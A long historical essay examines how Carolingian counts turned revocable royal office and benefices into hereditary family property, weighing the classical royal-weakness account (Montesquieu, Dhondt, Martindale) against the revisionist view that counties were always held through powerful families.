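# How Carolingian counts and dukes turned royal office into hereditary property

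## Counts, benefices and royal appointment under the early Carolingians

A count (Latin *comes*) was a royal officer in the Frankish kingdoms, which at their widest covered most of what is now France, western Germany, the Low Countries and northern Italy. He judged, raised troops and collected dues for the king within a district, and the word county meant both the district and his powers there. In the eighth and ninth centuries kings chose their counts, rewarded them mainly with the use of land, and could in principle dismiss them. By the eleventh century most counties in France, and many elsewhere, passed from father to son as family possessions. Some families ruled groups of counties with little royal interference. Historians call such a group a principality, and Flanders is a standard example. Below these great families were castellans, who each held a castle and commanded and taxed the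 surrounding country.

Historians agree much more about the start and end of this change than about how it happened. Some hold that officers took what weak kings could no longer defend. Others answer that great families had held the counties all along, or that kings had good reasons for letting sons succeed. All these accounts concern entrenchment, the process by which revocable authority becomes too damaging, or seems too wrong, to revoke. Choosing between them requires knowing what a king gave a count around 800, on what terms, and what the king could take back.

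### From 751 to 987

The Carolingian family first governed the Franks as mayors of the palace, the chief officers of the Merovingian kings. In 751 the mayor Pippin the Short took the crown. His son Charlemagne reigned from 768 to 814, conquered Saxony and the Lombard kingdom of Italy, and became emperor at Rome in 800. Charlemagne's son Louis the Pious ruled until 840.

Louis's three surviving sons then fought over the inheritance and divided it in 843 by the Treaty of Verdun. Charles the Bald took the west, which became France; Louis the German took the east; and Lothar, the eldest, took a long strip between them, together with Italy and the title of emperor. Charles the Fat, a son of Louis the German, briefly reunited most of the empire in the 880s, but it broke up for good in 888 after his fall, and several of the kingdoms chose kings from outside the male Carolingian line. In the west,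 the crown moved between the Carolingians and their rivals for a century. In 987 the magnates passed over the last Carolingian claimant and elected Hugh Capet, whose descendants, the Capetians, ruled France for centuries.

### How a king delegated power to a count

Charlemagne had no standing army, police force or large staff of loyal administrators, and news travelled slowly, as the textbook introduction to Macmillan's *General Capitulary for the Missi* points out. He therefore had little choice but to delegate, and he governed each district through one man based there.

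Counts first held their counties by royal appointment. Zotz's *In Office and Dignity* (1993) finds that the Latin words for such a post changed with royal ambition. From about 775, royal documents began to call the count's office or district a *ministerium*, a word that had until then meant service inside a household. This usage faded after about 840, when *comitatus* ("county") replaced it. Even when *ministerium* was most in use, writers almost never called a count the king's *minister* ("servant"). Counts shared in a task that belonged to the whole realm and that the king headed, and Zotz suspects that noble pride kept writers from using the term. The most common word for a high secular post was *honor*. Its plural, *honores*, came to mean an office together with its lands and revenues, all of which the king granted.

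In 802 Charlemagne issued a capitulary, a written set of royal decisions divided into chapters, ordering every man in his realm, down to boys of twelve, to promise him as emperor the fidelity they had promised him as king. According to the translation in Fordham University's *General Capitulary of the Missi*, many people had thought the oath only bound them not to attack his life, bring his enemies into the realm or hide another man's treachery. Charlemagne wanted it announced in public that the oath also forbade a man to conceal the emperor's land or serfs, ignore a summons to war, or lay waste to a royal benefice or make it his own property. A benefice was land that a lord granted for use, usually for life and in return for service, while he kept the ownership.

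A count could also be the king's vassal, a free man who had bound himself to a lord by a personal oath of service. This tie was meant to last. In an eighth-century form for commendation, the act by which a man entered a lord's protection, the man gives up any right to leave for the rest of his life (English translation in the Ames Foundation's *Documents of Continental Feudalism*). He is poor and asks for food and clothing, so the form shows the bond at its lowest social level. In 816, Louis the Pious listed the wrongs that entitled a vassal to leave his lord, such as the lord plotting against his life or committing adultery with his wife.

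The count's main duties were judging and soldiering. He held the public court of his district and could enforce orders with fines. For the conquered Saxons, Charlemagne set these at 60 solidi for feuding and the greater crimes and 15 for lesser ones, according to Milestone Documents' *Capitulary for Saxony*. In 743 Charlemagne's uncle Carloman had fixed the yearly rent of a whole farm on church land at one solidus, or twelve silver pennies, so the larger fine was ruinous for an ordinary farmer. Under the same law for Saxony, anyone who killed a count forfeited his property to the king and became the king's serf.

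The count had to know who owed military service before the summons arrived. According to David Bachrach, who works on medieval armies, Charles the Bald followed the model of Charlemagne's edicts in 864 when he ordered counts and royal envoys to investigate the wealth of every free man in the district and draw up lists. Men rich enough went in person. Poorer men formed groups of two to five, and each group paid for one member to go. The poorest built bridges and forts or guarded them. These lists gave a count considerable private leverage, since he could do a friend a favour by leaving him off. Charlemagne had forbidden counts in 802 to excuse men because of kinship, flattery or gifts, and in 866 his great-grandson Louis II of Italy still had to forbid counts to excuse anyone on their own authority.

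A king could place land outside a count's authority by granting a church or a favoured layman an immunity, which barred public officials from entering the estate to try cases or collect taxes. In 845 Louis the German confirmed that the bishop of Hildesheim, not the local count, would call up the men who lived on the bishopric's lands.

Counts drew no salary. They lived on a share of the fines and on land, part of which belonged to the post and part of which the king granted to them personally as benefices. As late as 899, Emperor Arnulf referred to what had until then belonged to the office of a Count Iring. The phrase, which Zotz quotes, fits the idea of an endowment meant to pass from one officeholder to the next. Most royal benefices came from the fisc, the king's own estates, but others came from the church. In 743 Carloman had taken church estates to support his soldiers. Each estate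 was to return to the church when the soldier died, unless the ruler found it necessary to grant it out again. Paying officers in land saved the king from collecting and shipping revenue, but it also left each count managing his own pay far from the court, often for decades.

### The king's envoys

A king sent out *missi dominici*, envoys who inspected his counts and carried his orders. In 802 Charlemagne chose archbishops, bishops, abbots and pious laymen for this work. They were to look into any complaint of injustice, put it right together with the count if they could, and otherwise refer it to the emperor with a report. In separate instructions of the same year he named men and routes. Archbishop Magnus and Count Godefred had to travel from Orléans to the Seine, then to Troyes, Langres and Besançon, across to Autun, and back along the Loire. Their checklist included the morals of monks,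 the coastal fleet, and men who had let royal benefices run down while they restored their own property.

The missi lapsed for a long time in the west, until Charles the Bald revived them. He and his half-brother Lothar agreed to the revival at Valenciennes in 853, and that November, at Servais, Charles divided the Frankish and Burgundian parts of his kingdom into twelve districts with three or four missi each. Ten of the districts centred on Reims; Laon; Noyon with Flanders; Paris; Rouen and Amiens; the coast around Bayeux and Avranches; Le Mans, Angers and Tours; Blois, Orléans and Chartres; Troyes; and Nevers with Auxerre. The eleventh, listed as the counties of Milo and Isembard, included Autun and Mâcon, and the twelfth consisted of the counties of Berengar, Engiscalc, Gerard and Reginar.

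Every team of missi (royal envoys) but one included a bishop. Among the laymen, Berengar and Engiscalc were both missi for the district that contained their own counties. A Waltcaud served in the district that contained Waltcaud's counties, and a Harduin in the one that contained Harduin's. These were very likely the same men, which would mean that in a quarter of the districts the king had appointed counts to inspect their own counties. He may have had no better candidates, because a stranger without land or followers in the area could hardly have made a count obey.

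At Herstal in 779 Charlemagne ruled that anyone who held an immunity and failed to hand over robbers to the count's court should lose his benefice and his *honor*. Charlemagne threatened royal vassals with the same penalty. A count in Saxony who broke one of that region's rules would lose his office. The law therefore let kings threaten removal, however they used that threat against powerful men between 802 and 877.

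### One count, three kinds of holding

Suppose that in 800 a fictional count, Rotger, holds a county on the Loire. The king appointed him to the post, which comes with some estates. The king also granted him a village from the fisc as a benefice. Rotger also owns a vineyard and some farms that his father left him. This property is an allod, meaning land in full ownership, which he could sell or leave to his heirs. Rotger has one son, Hugo, and dies that winter.

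| | Office and its estates | Benefice | Allod |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Rotger got it | The king appointed him | The king granted the use of a royal village | His father left it to him |
| How long he may keep it | As long as the king leaves him in post | Usually for life, while he serves | Without limit |
| May he sell it? | No | No | Yes |
| What Hugo can claim in 800 | Nothing; the king may appoint him or someone else | Nothing; the king may grant it again or take it back | All of it |

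Charlemagne himself relied on the distinction between a benefice, which depended on a living relationship with a lord, and an allod, which did not. In 806 he planned the division of his empire among three sons and had to decide what would happen to men with land in more than one kingdom. He ruled that after his death each man should hold benefices only in his own lord's kingdom, to prevent quarrels, but could keep his inheritance in whichever kingdom it lay.

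Hugo's claim to his father's county was weak, but the king might well give it to him. Historians of the counties call such a grant of a dead man's office to his heir confirmation, though in the study of charters the word covers any document that renews an earlier grant. Confirmation leaves the king a formal choice, even if he always chooses the son. Custom favoured the family in the case of benefices too. Land that a church let out for life, which documents call a *precaria* as well as a benefice, reverted to the church in theory, but in practice the church often let it again to the last holder's successors, according to the student guide *Early Medieval Charters*, from The Making of Charlemagne's Europe, a database project at King's College London. Sometimes the original agreement provided for an heir. In 769 a couple called Chrodhoch and Raginswinda gave their property to the monastery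 of St Gall and took it back for a yearly rent of twenty barrels of beer, some bread and a piglet, and the agreement let any son they might have hold it on the same terms.

In 814 Count Orendil gave property to the church of Freising in Bavaria on condition that if one of his sons proved worthy of the office of count, that son would hold the property from the church as a benefice. (Older books would call this a fief, a word historians now use warily.) Zotz sees the gift as a sign of how a family could tie its own land to the hope of keeping a countship. Orendil thought it likely enough that a son would become count to plan for it, but he knew that he could not leave the office in his will.

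### The complaint from Nijmegen

In March 806, at Nijmegen, Charlemagne gave his missi new instructions, and two of the chapters show that the distinction between benefice and allod was already breaking down in places. According to chapter 6, he had heard that counts and other holders of royal benefices were improving their own property at the expense of the benefices. They made serfs who belonged to the royal estates work on this property instead, so the estates lay waste and the people on them suffered.

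Chapter 7 describes a cleverer scheme. Charlemagne had heard that some men passed their benefices to others in full ownership, then bought the same land back in the public court as an allod. He told the missi that people who did this "break the faith which they promised us" (in the Ames Foundation's translation), and he could mean this literally because of what he had put into the oath of 802.

Rotger could have passed off the king's village as his own property by selling it to a cousin and buying it back some months later in open court. Neither man would have had title to it, but Rotger could now name a seller, a price and witnesses. If an envoy asked ten years later how he had acquired the village, he could describe the purchase and leave out the king's grant. When he died, Hugo would inherit it. The count normally presided over the public court, which probably helped, although Charlemagne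 did not mention this.

A dispute from central Italy shows that a claim to property could depend on how it was first acquired. In 776 the bishop of Rieti claimed a farmhouse that a dying man called Lupo had given to his church. The abbot of Farfa replied that Lupo had never owned it. According to the abbot, Lupo's father Liutpert had for many years been the agent of the public estate to which the farmhouse belonged, and had seized it for himself. The abbot also said that the duke of Spoleto had already told the church of Rieti to show how the palace had granted the farmhouse to Liutpert. This account comes from one side of the dispute and was preserved by that side's monastery. It also concerns an estate manager in a former Lombard duchy that Charlemagne had ruled for only two years. Still, it shows an officer's son giving away public property as a family possession, and a judge testing the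 claim by asking about the original royal grant. A holder who staged a sale could cite that more recent transaction instead.

Charlemagne's evidence at Nijmegen was hearsay ("we have heard"), without names or numbers, so nobody can say how much land the fisc lost in this way. But he had forbidden the conversion of benefices into private property in 802, listed the running down of benefices among the matters his envoys were to check that same year, and returned to both problems in 806, at the height of his power. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which officers began taking royal land only once kings grew weak. However, both chapters are about land, and neither refers to counts treating the county itself as their own or to sons claiming their fathers' posts. Inheritance of office came up later, most famously in the capitulary that Charles the Bald issued at Quierzy in 877.

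### What survives, and who kept it

Historians reconstruct all this chiefly from capitularies, charters and annals, and each kind of text favours kings or churches. A capitulary records what a king wanted. Its force seems to have come from his spoken word, as the teaching text *Capitularies* explains; the court kept written versions and the missi spread them. Only scattered copies survive. Capitularia's *Capitulare missorum Niumagae datum* (2021), part of the Cologne edition of these laws, lists fourteen manuscripts for the Nijmegen text, besides the extracts in Ansegis's ninth-century collection. Modern editors have sometimes disagreed about where one text ends and another begins. Kikuchi points out that for 809 Georg Heinrich Pertz printed a single capitulary of 25 clauses, whereas Alfred Boretius, who had more manuscripts, printed three separate documents.

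Charters, the short documents that record gifts, sales, leases and lawsuits, give a closer view of daily practice. About 4,500 survive from Charlemagne's reign, according to The Making of Charlemagne's Europe. Some 180 are the king's own, and churches and monasteries preserved virtually all the rest. More than three quarters record gifts or transfers to religious houses. Most survive only in later copies, a few made as much as four centuries afterwards. Laymen had documents too, but their archives are almost entirely lost because families died out while most abbeys lasted. The lawsuit records are also biased, since monasteries had good reason to keep the judgments they won and discard those they lost.

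Annals, the year-by-year chronicles, report the rise and fall of great men, but their wording can be ambiguous. Under the year 892, the annalist of Fulda wrote that Poppo, duke of the Thuringians, lost his *honores*, while the chronicler Regino of Prüm wrote that he lost his *dignitates* (dignities). Zotz warns that *honores* could by then mean either offices or landholdings, so without a second source like Regino, a reader often cannot tell which a man had lost.

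Gaps in the written record matter most for ordinary successions. If a son took over his father's county around 820 with the king's approval and no rival, monks and annalists had little reason to record it, and any document of his own has most likely been lost with his family's papers.

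## The view that officials usurped what weak kings could no longer defend

The oldest explanation is royal weakness. In this account, kings gave away land in return for loyalty until they had little left, and counts then kept offices that no king was strong enough to take back. Montesquieu set out most of it in 1748 in the last book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, titled "Theory of the Feudal Laws among the Franks". In the twentieth century the medievalists François-Louis Ganshof of Belgium and Marc Bloch of France put the bond between lord and vassal at its centre. In 1948 Jan Dhondt, another Belgian, tried to measure how much land the kings had lost.

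Montesquieu began his account well before the Carolingians, with counts who he thought had at first served for a year at a time and soon began paying to stay on. His example came from the sixth-century bishop and historian Gregory of Tours. Peonius, count of Auxerre, sent his son Mummolus to King Guntram with money to have his appointment renewed, but Mummolus used the money to get the post for himself. Montesquieu saw this as an early corruption of royal favour, although the king in the story could still replace a count in return for money.

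Land became hereditary before office did. Montesquieu wrote that giving up "some acres of land was no great matter", whereas a king who gave up the right to fill the great offices gave up his power. He found model documents from the time of the mayors of the palace in which the king granted estates to a man and his heirs, and inferred that many royal grants were already hereditary before 751. Counties became hereditary only under Charles the Bald, who in Montesquieu's reading ordered that a count's office should go to his children. That order was the capitulary of Quierzy, which historians long treated as the founding text of hereditary office.

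### From a tighter bond to a family possession

On this account, the trouble started when kings tried to control counts better by making them vassals, so that a count who ignored an order also broke his word to his lord. Ganshof described the Carolingians as using vassalage to make their government effective. According to the introductory history on Ellopos, a website of historical texts, the spread of vassalage to counts was more important for the future than the homage that members of the royal family did for their lands.

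The same man now held a county and perhaps several benefices from the king under one oath. A vassal expected to keep his benefice for as long as he served faithfully. Once counts thought of their counties in the same way, a king could no longer replace a count merely because he had found a better man, but had to show that the count had failed him.

Benefices were also becoming hereditary. In law a benefice ended when either the lord or the tenant died, as Ellopos notes, so even a faithful vassal needed a new grant whenever a king died, and families asked for the same land again. Montesquieu gave another reason for the change. Some benefices had begun as private property that the owner gave to the king and received back for life, naming the heirs who were to have it after him. Few men would do this if their children stood to lose the land. In the 840s Charles the Bald and his brothers agreed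 that any free man could choose the king or a noble as his lord, and Montesquieu thought this opened the way to many more such conversions. Marc Bloch called one chapter of *Feudal Society* "The Fief Becomes the Patrimony of the Vassal". A count's son could now expect his father's office for the same reason that a vassal's son expected his father's land.

Kings also gave land away outright. Montesquieu relied on Nithard, a grandson of Charlemagne who wrote a history on Charles the Bald's orders. Nithard accused Adelhard, a favourite of Louis the Pious, of persuading the emperor to give crown land to anyone who asked. When Louis's sons fought over their inheritance, each used church estates to win nobles' support. Every gift left a king with less to give, and men who had already been rewarded could wait for a better offer. According to Montesquieu, the treasury was so empty by Charles the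 Bald's reign that men had to pay to keep their posts.

When a count then refused to leave office, the king had few means of removing him. The missi had been the main check on counts. After the empire broke up, that check disappeared, but the counts kept their powers and the profits of office. Montesquieu added that while a king chose the count, the count's vassals and the estates attached to the county were within the king's reach. Once a family owned the county, those men answered to the family. A king who wanted to remove a count therefore had to find soldiers elsewhere, and other counties were also becoming hereditary. Counts later had similar trouble with the men beneath them, and in *Feudal Society, Volume 2*, Bloch traced the path "From Territorial Principalities to Castellanies". By Montesquieu's account, the last Carolingians held little beyond the cities of Reims and Laon, and the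 crown went to Hugh Capet, who held Paris and Orléans.

This account is attractive because each step made sense to the king who took it and made the next harder to avoid, so no king had to intend the result. The word "usurped" fits only the end of the process. Kings chose to swear in their counts as vassals, reward their followers and let sons keep their fathers' benefices, and Montesquieu blamed Charles the Bald's poor judgement as much as the counts' greed. Brigitte Kasten recounts how historians since Ganshof have fiercely attacked the idea that medieval kings ruled mainly through ties between lords and vassals. If the critics are right, the argument about oaths and benefices weakens, but the argument about royal land does not depend on it.

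### Counting the lost estates

Dhondt's *Etudes sur la naissance des principautes territoriales en France* (1948) made the argument about land much more precise. Dhondt, an archivist and professor at Ghent, had planned a general account of how the principalities arose, but found that he had to work out the origins of each one himself. Earlier writers had collected examples of lost royal land from all sorts of evidence. Dhondt systematically listed diplomas, the sealed charters with which kings made their most important grants, from the middle of the eighth century to 987, and noted which estates in the western lands each king had given away. He meant to leave out waste land, forests, and property that a king was returning to a church.

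His unit was the villa, a rural estate that usually came with the people who worked it. Jane Martindale reports his totals in *The Kingdom of Aquitaine and the »Dissolution of the Carolingian Fisc«*, published in the journal *Francia* in 1983. The reign lengths and yearly averages below are calculated from them.

| King | Villae given away | Reign | Villae a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, whole empire | 18 | 46 years | 0.4 |
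| Louis the Pious, western lands only | 28 | 26 years | 1.1 |
| Charles the Bald | 72 | 37 years | 1.9 |

Charles the Bald gave away four times as many villae as his grandfather (a rise of 300 per cent, not the 400 in Martindale's summary). Gifts became rare after him, and Dhondt found only two for the years from 936 to 987. He concluded that Charles had left his successors with almost nothing, and that the last Carolingians got by on a few estates north of the Seine. The dynasty's power had been based on land, and Dhondt doubted that an economy based almost entirely on land could support a large centralised state.

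Historians largely accepted this, although Dhondt called the table provisional. Nobody knows how many villae the fisc contained, so the 118 recorded losses in 109 years could have been ruinous or minor. Dhondt also counted only losses, not gains such as estates confiscated from rebels. The drop in grants after 936 could mean that kings had almost nothing left to give, or that distant nobles no longer bothered to ask.

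François Bougard cites Paul Darmstädter, who in 1896 put the loss of royal land in Lombardy and Piedmont at 5 per cent for the Lombard period, 27 per cent for the Carolingian years from 774 to 887, and 41 per cent for 887 to 962. If these figures are roughly right, the heaviest losses there came after Carolingian rule had collapsed.

### Martindale's test in Aquitaine

Martindale tested Dhondt's method on Aquitaine, the country between the Loire and the Pyrenees, together with Septimania, the Mediterranean coast around Narbonne. Charlemagne had made the region a kingdom for his infant son Louis. Louis later gave it to his own son Pippin I, whose son Pippin II then fought Charles the Bald for it. Dhondt had left out the diplomas of the two Pippins. The nobles of Aquitaine were also notoriously disobedient, so if giving away land had destroyed royal authority, gifts should have been especially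 common there.

She found 54 grants she could trust, dating from the late eighth century to 877. Charlemagne made four, Louis the Pious eight, his son Lothar one, Pippin I eight, Pippin II four and Charles the Bald 29. Charles's grants were also bigger. Before 840 a king hardly ever gave away more than one villa at a time, while about half of Charles's grants involved several. Dhondt was therefore right about the direction of change.

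Even so, Charles made fewer than one grant a year in a region that covered a third or more of his kingdom, and many of the grants did him little harm. Some confirmed earlier gifts. Others concerned waste land in Septimania that settlers, often refugees from Spain, had cleared with royal permission, and that had probably brought the king no income before. Dhondt also accepted a diploma in which Louis the Pious supposedly gave five villae to the archbishopric of Auch, but it was a much later forgery. If he counted all five villae, they made up more than a sixth of his total for Louis.

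The recipients do not fit the theory well either. Only 26 of the 54 grants went to laymen, and few of those men came from the great families. Oliba was the only count who received land directly by diploma, in 870 and 877, and his grants were among the most generous. But the second consisted of land that Charles had confiscated from a disloyal count, Miro. Charles was passing one magnate's property to another, which a tally of royal gifts would treat as a pure loss.

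Martindale also cleared Louis the Pious of the charge that he had squandered the royal estates in Aquitaine as a young man. An anonymous biographer known as the Astronomer wrote that Charlemagne once asked his son why he was so poor that he could not offer even a small present unless someone requested it. Louis answered that the great men were looking after their own interests and turning public estates into private ones, so that he was "lord only in name". Charlemagne sent two officials, including the count who managed his own estates, and they recovered the land. Louis then wintered at four palaces in rotation, so that each had three years to build up supplies. Dhondt took the story as early proof of lifelong extravagance, but no genuine diploma survives in which Louis gave away land before 814, and the story ends with a strong king recovering the estates.

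The most damaging problem for Dhondt's method is that kings normally granted benefices by word of mouth. The collection of model documents from Louis's court does not include a form for such a grant. Benefices usually appear in diplomas only when the king was giving the same land away for good. In 825, for instance, Pippin I gave the villa of Tizay to the monks of Saint-Maixent at the request of a Count Bernard, who already held it as a benefice and received everything it produced. If Bernard had not wanted to endow a monastery, nobody would now know that Tizay had belonged to the king. In 847 Charles the Bald gave the monks of Saint-Philibert the estate of Doué, which had been one of his father's four winter palaces and was already in a vassal's hands.

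In 848 Pippin II gave the villa of Chameyrac, near Limoges, in full ownership to Archbishop Rodulf of Bourges. Sixteen years later Charles the Bald treated it as a benefice that Rodulf held from him, and gave it to Rodulf's new monastery at Beaulieu. Rodulf had probably been collecting the income all along, whichever king was right about his title. Martindale points out that the king lost the income from an estate when he granted it as a benefice, but lost the legal title only when he granted ownership. Dhondt could count only the grants of ownership, so his dates for the decline are too late by an unknown margin. His table also omits estates that men simply kept. Martindale argues that the diplomas record only a small part of the losses.

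One surviving example shows how a family kept such land. In July 876 Charles the Bald granted two villae near Limoges to his follower Hildebert as a benefice for the lifetimes of Hildebert and his son. The king's diploma is the only one from Aquitaine that records the creation of a benefice. In 914 Hildebert's son Hildegar gave one of the villae to Limoges cathedral, calling it his allod, inherited "most justly" from his parents. Charles's diploma apparently entered the cathedral's archive at the same time, so any literate canon could have seen that Hildegar had no right to give the land away. By then no king was in a position to object. Hildebert's descendants held the viscounty of Limoges for centuries.

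Something similar may have happened at Chasseneuil, the palace near Poitiers where Louis the Pious was born. It disappears from the documents after the 830s. About two centuries later Duke William of Aquitaine gave it to the count of Angoulême, and he too called it his allod. No royal grant survives, and there may never have been one.

These cases undermine Dhondt's arithmetic, but they support the older claim that officers and vassals took what the king had lent them. Martindale argues that they could get away with it because the king stopped coming. Louis and Pippin I lived mostly on their country estates, and of the 32 dated diplomas issued before 840, only two came from the city of Poitiers and two more from monasteries in towns. Charles the Bald stayed in cities when he visited, but he hardly visited after 854. He made two of his sons kings of Aquitaine in turn but allowed neither to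 issue documents. A steward had little reason to store grain for a court that rarely came, and a count in charge of royal estates had little reason to fear an inspection. Martindale writes that many losses "seem to have been the consequence of royal weakness rather than their cause".

This reversal is persuasive for Aquitaine but not conclusive for the whole kingdom. The Carolingians had conquered Aquitaine, and their richest estates and main residences lay north of the Loire, where gifts of land may have hurt them more. Martindale could trace only a handful of estates, and she presented her account of what happened to the other palaces as a hypothesis. She kept Dhondt's premise that royal power rested on land and shrank where kings lost much of it. But she removed the evidence that kings had ruined themselves by generosity, and with it any reliable measure of how poor they were at a given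 date.

### Poverty and resistance as tests

If the classical account is right, hereditary counties should have spread as kings grew poorer. Sons should rarely have followed their fathers under Charlemagne, more often after 840, and almost always once the last Carolingians had little to give. Inheritance should also have come later where kings stayed richer. Montesquieu believed this happened in Germany, which suffered less from raiders and whose kings therefore depended less on their vassals. He thought Germany in 1024 was roughly where France had been under Charles the Bald. Since Martindale, the order of events within each region also matters, because a king should have run short of land before he lost control of the offices there.

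Charlemagne was already complaining of dishonest counts at Nijmegen, so their misconduct does not help decide whether offices became hereditary because kings were weak. In his reign a Count Milo of Narbonne claimed some forty villae that belonged to the archbishop, saying that the king had given them to him as a benefice, but he could produce no proof. Better evidence comes from cases in which a king with land to give and a free choice of candidates still let the son succeed, and from cases in which a poor king still moved his counts around.

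If officials usurped their counties, kings should have resisted at every stage by refusing sons, appointing outsiders and dismissing counts who failed them, and should have confirmed heirs only when they had no alternative. Montesquieu fits this view awkwardly, because in his account Charles the Bald made inheritance the law. He did argue that nobles extorted gifts from the warring royal brothers, and a defender of the classical account has to show that kings gave up their counties under the same kind of pressure. If a king willingly passed a county to a count's son when he could have installed an available rival, neither royal poverty nor usurpation can explain the succession.

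## The view that counties were always held through powerful families

Some historians think the classical account is wrong about who the counts were. They argue that Charlemagne gave counties to men whose families already dominated the surrounding country, or who could marry into such families, and that he expected to keep dealing with those families after a count died. On this view, a son who succeeded his father as count around 820 took nothing that the king had ever firmly held.

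The German historian Gerd Tellenbach laid the ground for this view in a 1939 book on kings and peoples in early Germany, which identified an imperial aristocracy, a small set of great families who intermarried and held high office across the Carolingian empire. He and his pupils at Freiburg reconstructed these families person by person, partly from books in which monks listed the people they prayed for. Tellenbach gave kings a larger role than many later writers did. Bouchard (1986) points out in *Family Structure and Family Consciousness among the Aristocracy* that he was the first to show convincingly that counts appointed by the emperors governed the ninth-century empire, rather than hereditary dukes at the head of each people. Kings could choose their counts, but they mostly chose among people who were related to one another.

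Karl Ferdinand Werner traced the princely families of tenth-century France back into the ninth century. Stuart Airlie described kings as partners of the nobility. Matthew Innes, in *State and Society in the Early Middle Ages* (2000), denied that counts held delegated power at all.

### What a family had and what a king could add

A great family could be rich without a king. It had its own estates, neighbours who looked to it for protection or a good marriage, and often a monastery. Relatives gave the monastery land, a son or daughter of the family became its abbot or abbess, and the monks let much of the land to local people, who then had reason to stay on good terms with both the monks and the family. The monastery's land also stayed together, while heirs divided the family's private estates in every generation.

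The king could offer a powerful family the title of count, a place at court, the use of royal land, and support in quarrels with rivals. German historians call this advantage *Königsnähe*, closeness to the king. In return, the king got a count whom the local landowners would obey.

If Charlemagne had refused to let Hugo succeed his father Rotger, the fictional count on the Loire, and had sent a stranger, Hugo would still have owned the vineyard and the farms. His father's followers would still have lived nearby, and a cousin might have been the local abbot. The stranger would have had the title and the estates attached to the post, but he would have needed Hugo's friends to attend his court and bring men to the army. By choosing Hugo, the king avoided this problem, and Hugo still owed him the title. On this view, sons ordinarily succeeded their fathers because the bargain suited both sides,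 and their succession does not show whether the king was weak.

The handbook that Dhuoda, wife of Bernard of Septimania, wrote for her son William between 841 and 843 gives something close to a noble family's own view. William was sixteen and living at the court of Charles the Bald, partly as a hostage for his father's loyalty. Dhuoda told him to pray for the relatives on his father's side who had left the family their property, and hoped that he would please Charles well enough to be given *honores*. Stone points out in *Political culture and the changing role of countesses, 750-1050* that Dhuoda listed these relatives by name only, although one of them had been count of Toulouse. Janet Nelson reads the book as the work of an experienced courtier who probably expected the king and William's companions to see it, so Dhuoda may have been careful about what she claimed. Even so, she treated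 land as inherited from relatives and office as granted by the king.

### Lorsch and the middle Rhine

Innes built his case mainly on charters from the monasteries of Lorsch and Fulda, most of them from the late eighth and early ninth centuries. *Regna et Regnum* (Chandler, 2009), an essay on regional studies of the empire, sets out his argument. Innes took the Latin word *pagus* to mean a network of nobles who lived in the same area, whereas older historians took it to mean a district that a count administered. The leaders of these networks exercised power in person at public meetings, and the word for a county could also mean an assembly of local notables. A man needed land to compete for power, but land alone did not make him powerful.

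The founding of Lorsch shows how such a family worked. In 764 a religious woman called Willeswind and her son, Count Cancor, founded the monastery on the Rhine plain and gave it to a relative, Bishop Chrodegang of Metz. Willeswind supplied land she had inherited from her father. Innes argues that her backing may have decided whether the monastery succeeded, since her family had ties to the dukes of Thuringia and another woman of the family had helped found a monastery in Mainz. Her father had also been a count, but in the foundation charter she named him without the title. A chronicler at Lorsch called Cancor the "illustrious count of the Rhinegau" and Willeswind a count's widow, but only around 1170.

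The family did not keep Lorsch for long. By 772 both founders were dead, and Cancor's son Heimeric was in dispute with the monastery before Charlemagne. The abbot replied that Heimeric's father and grandmother had given the place to Chrodegang. Lorsch afterwards became a royal monastery. The king had used the same means as the nobles, with more success. Innes sees the change at Lorsch as part of a larger one, in which the Carolingians took over the networks of the middle Rhine and made the region one of the centres of their power.

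Chandler finds the argument intriguing but thinks that Innes's examples need more detail. He also asks what it implies for *honores*, since Louis the Pious took them back from two great counts in 828. He suggests that an office may have been something like a formal invitation into the highest circle of the realm. That would explain why men were so eager for office, but it leaves out the count's work in the courts and the army. A count's standing among his neighbours may explain how he got this work done, but the king had assigned it to him. Chandler also wonders whether counts in newly conquered lands such as Bavaria had a closer tie to a territory than those on the Rhine.

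### Alsace and the family monasteries

The Etichonids of Alsace are the best example of a family that lasted. They rose in the seventh century, produced a line of dukes in the eighth, and were patrons of Lure, Hohenburg and at least nine other monasteries in the region. Hummer argues in *Politics and Power in Early Medieval Europe* that monasteries gave such families a lasting basis for their power, because monks were supposed to keep their monastery and its property intact forever. Kings who wanted influence in Alsace had to work through the same monasteries and the people attached to them, so these local networks both made royal power possible there and limited it.

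In the tenth century, the Etichonids' standing still rested on their monasteries, more than two hundred years after the first were founded. Late in that century, monastic reformers began to free monasteries from the control of lay families, and Hummer thinks this, rather than the fall of the Carolingians, ended the arrangement. The Etichonids became the lords of Dabo and Eguisheim, whose descendants lived in hilltop castles. In 1049 Pope Leo IX, a member of this family, toured Alsace and proudly recalled the monasteries his kin had founded. He also made grants to Lure and Hohenburg, apparently without knowing that his ancestors had been their patrons too.

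If Hummer is right, the great change in Alsace came decades after the Carolingians had gone, and for reasons that had little to do with royal poverty. Fouracre (2007), in a review that calls the book first-rate, doubts that monasteries explain so much. Nearly all the evidence comes from monks, so it inevitably makes monasteries look central. Much of Hummer's material comes from Weissenburg, whose archive covers the country north of Alsace better than Alsace itself. The reform did not reach every monastery in the region, and lords had more cash to spend on stone castles from the early eleventh century. Fouracre also points out that a family had to be rich before it could endow a monastery. This last objection weakens Hummer's version but supports the wider revisionist case, because it places the family's wealth before both the monastery and the king's favour.

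### Fathers, sons and failed dynasties

It is less clear what sort of family held this power. In 1957 Karl Schmid, a member of Tellenbach's circle, argued that before about 1000 a noble belonged to a *Sippe*, a large and shifting group of relatives on both his father's and mother's sides. In Schmid's view, nobles only later thought of themselves as a *Geschlecht*, a line running from father to son and often named after a castle. Any king would have found it hard to shut a group as large as a *Sippe* out of a region, since other relatives would have remained to oppose him.

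Bouchard thinks the large kin group, or *Sippe*, was never the one that mattered for inheritance. The relatives Dhuoda told her son to honour were almost all the parents, brothers, sister and sons of her husband Bernard. Carolingian kings named their children after themselves and their own parents, brothers and sisters, and hardly ever after the mother's relatives. Charlemagne named a daughter Hildegard after his wife, but she was the fifth daughter of the marriage. Schmid's followers used the long lists of relatives and friends that nobles had entered in monastic prayer books as evidence for the *Sippe*. Bouchard replies that people also asked monks to pray for their lords and servants, whom nobody would count as heirs.

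The men who inherited together were therefore few, and brothers were often rivals. Bouchard follows Dhuoda's family through six generations to show how badly such a small group could fare. Charles the Bald had Dhuoda's husband, Bernard, put to death in 844, and in 850 he executed their son William, who had tried to recover his father's county of Barcelona. The younger son, Bernard Plantapilosa, was fighting the king in 864 but later became one of his trusted counsellors. In 872 Bernard killed the marquis of Toulouse and took his *honores*. He left a large inheritance to his son, William the Pious of Aquitaine. But William outlived his only known son, his nephews died soon after him, and the duchy went to the unrelated counts of Poitiers.

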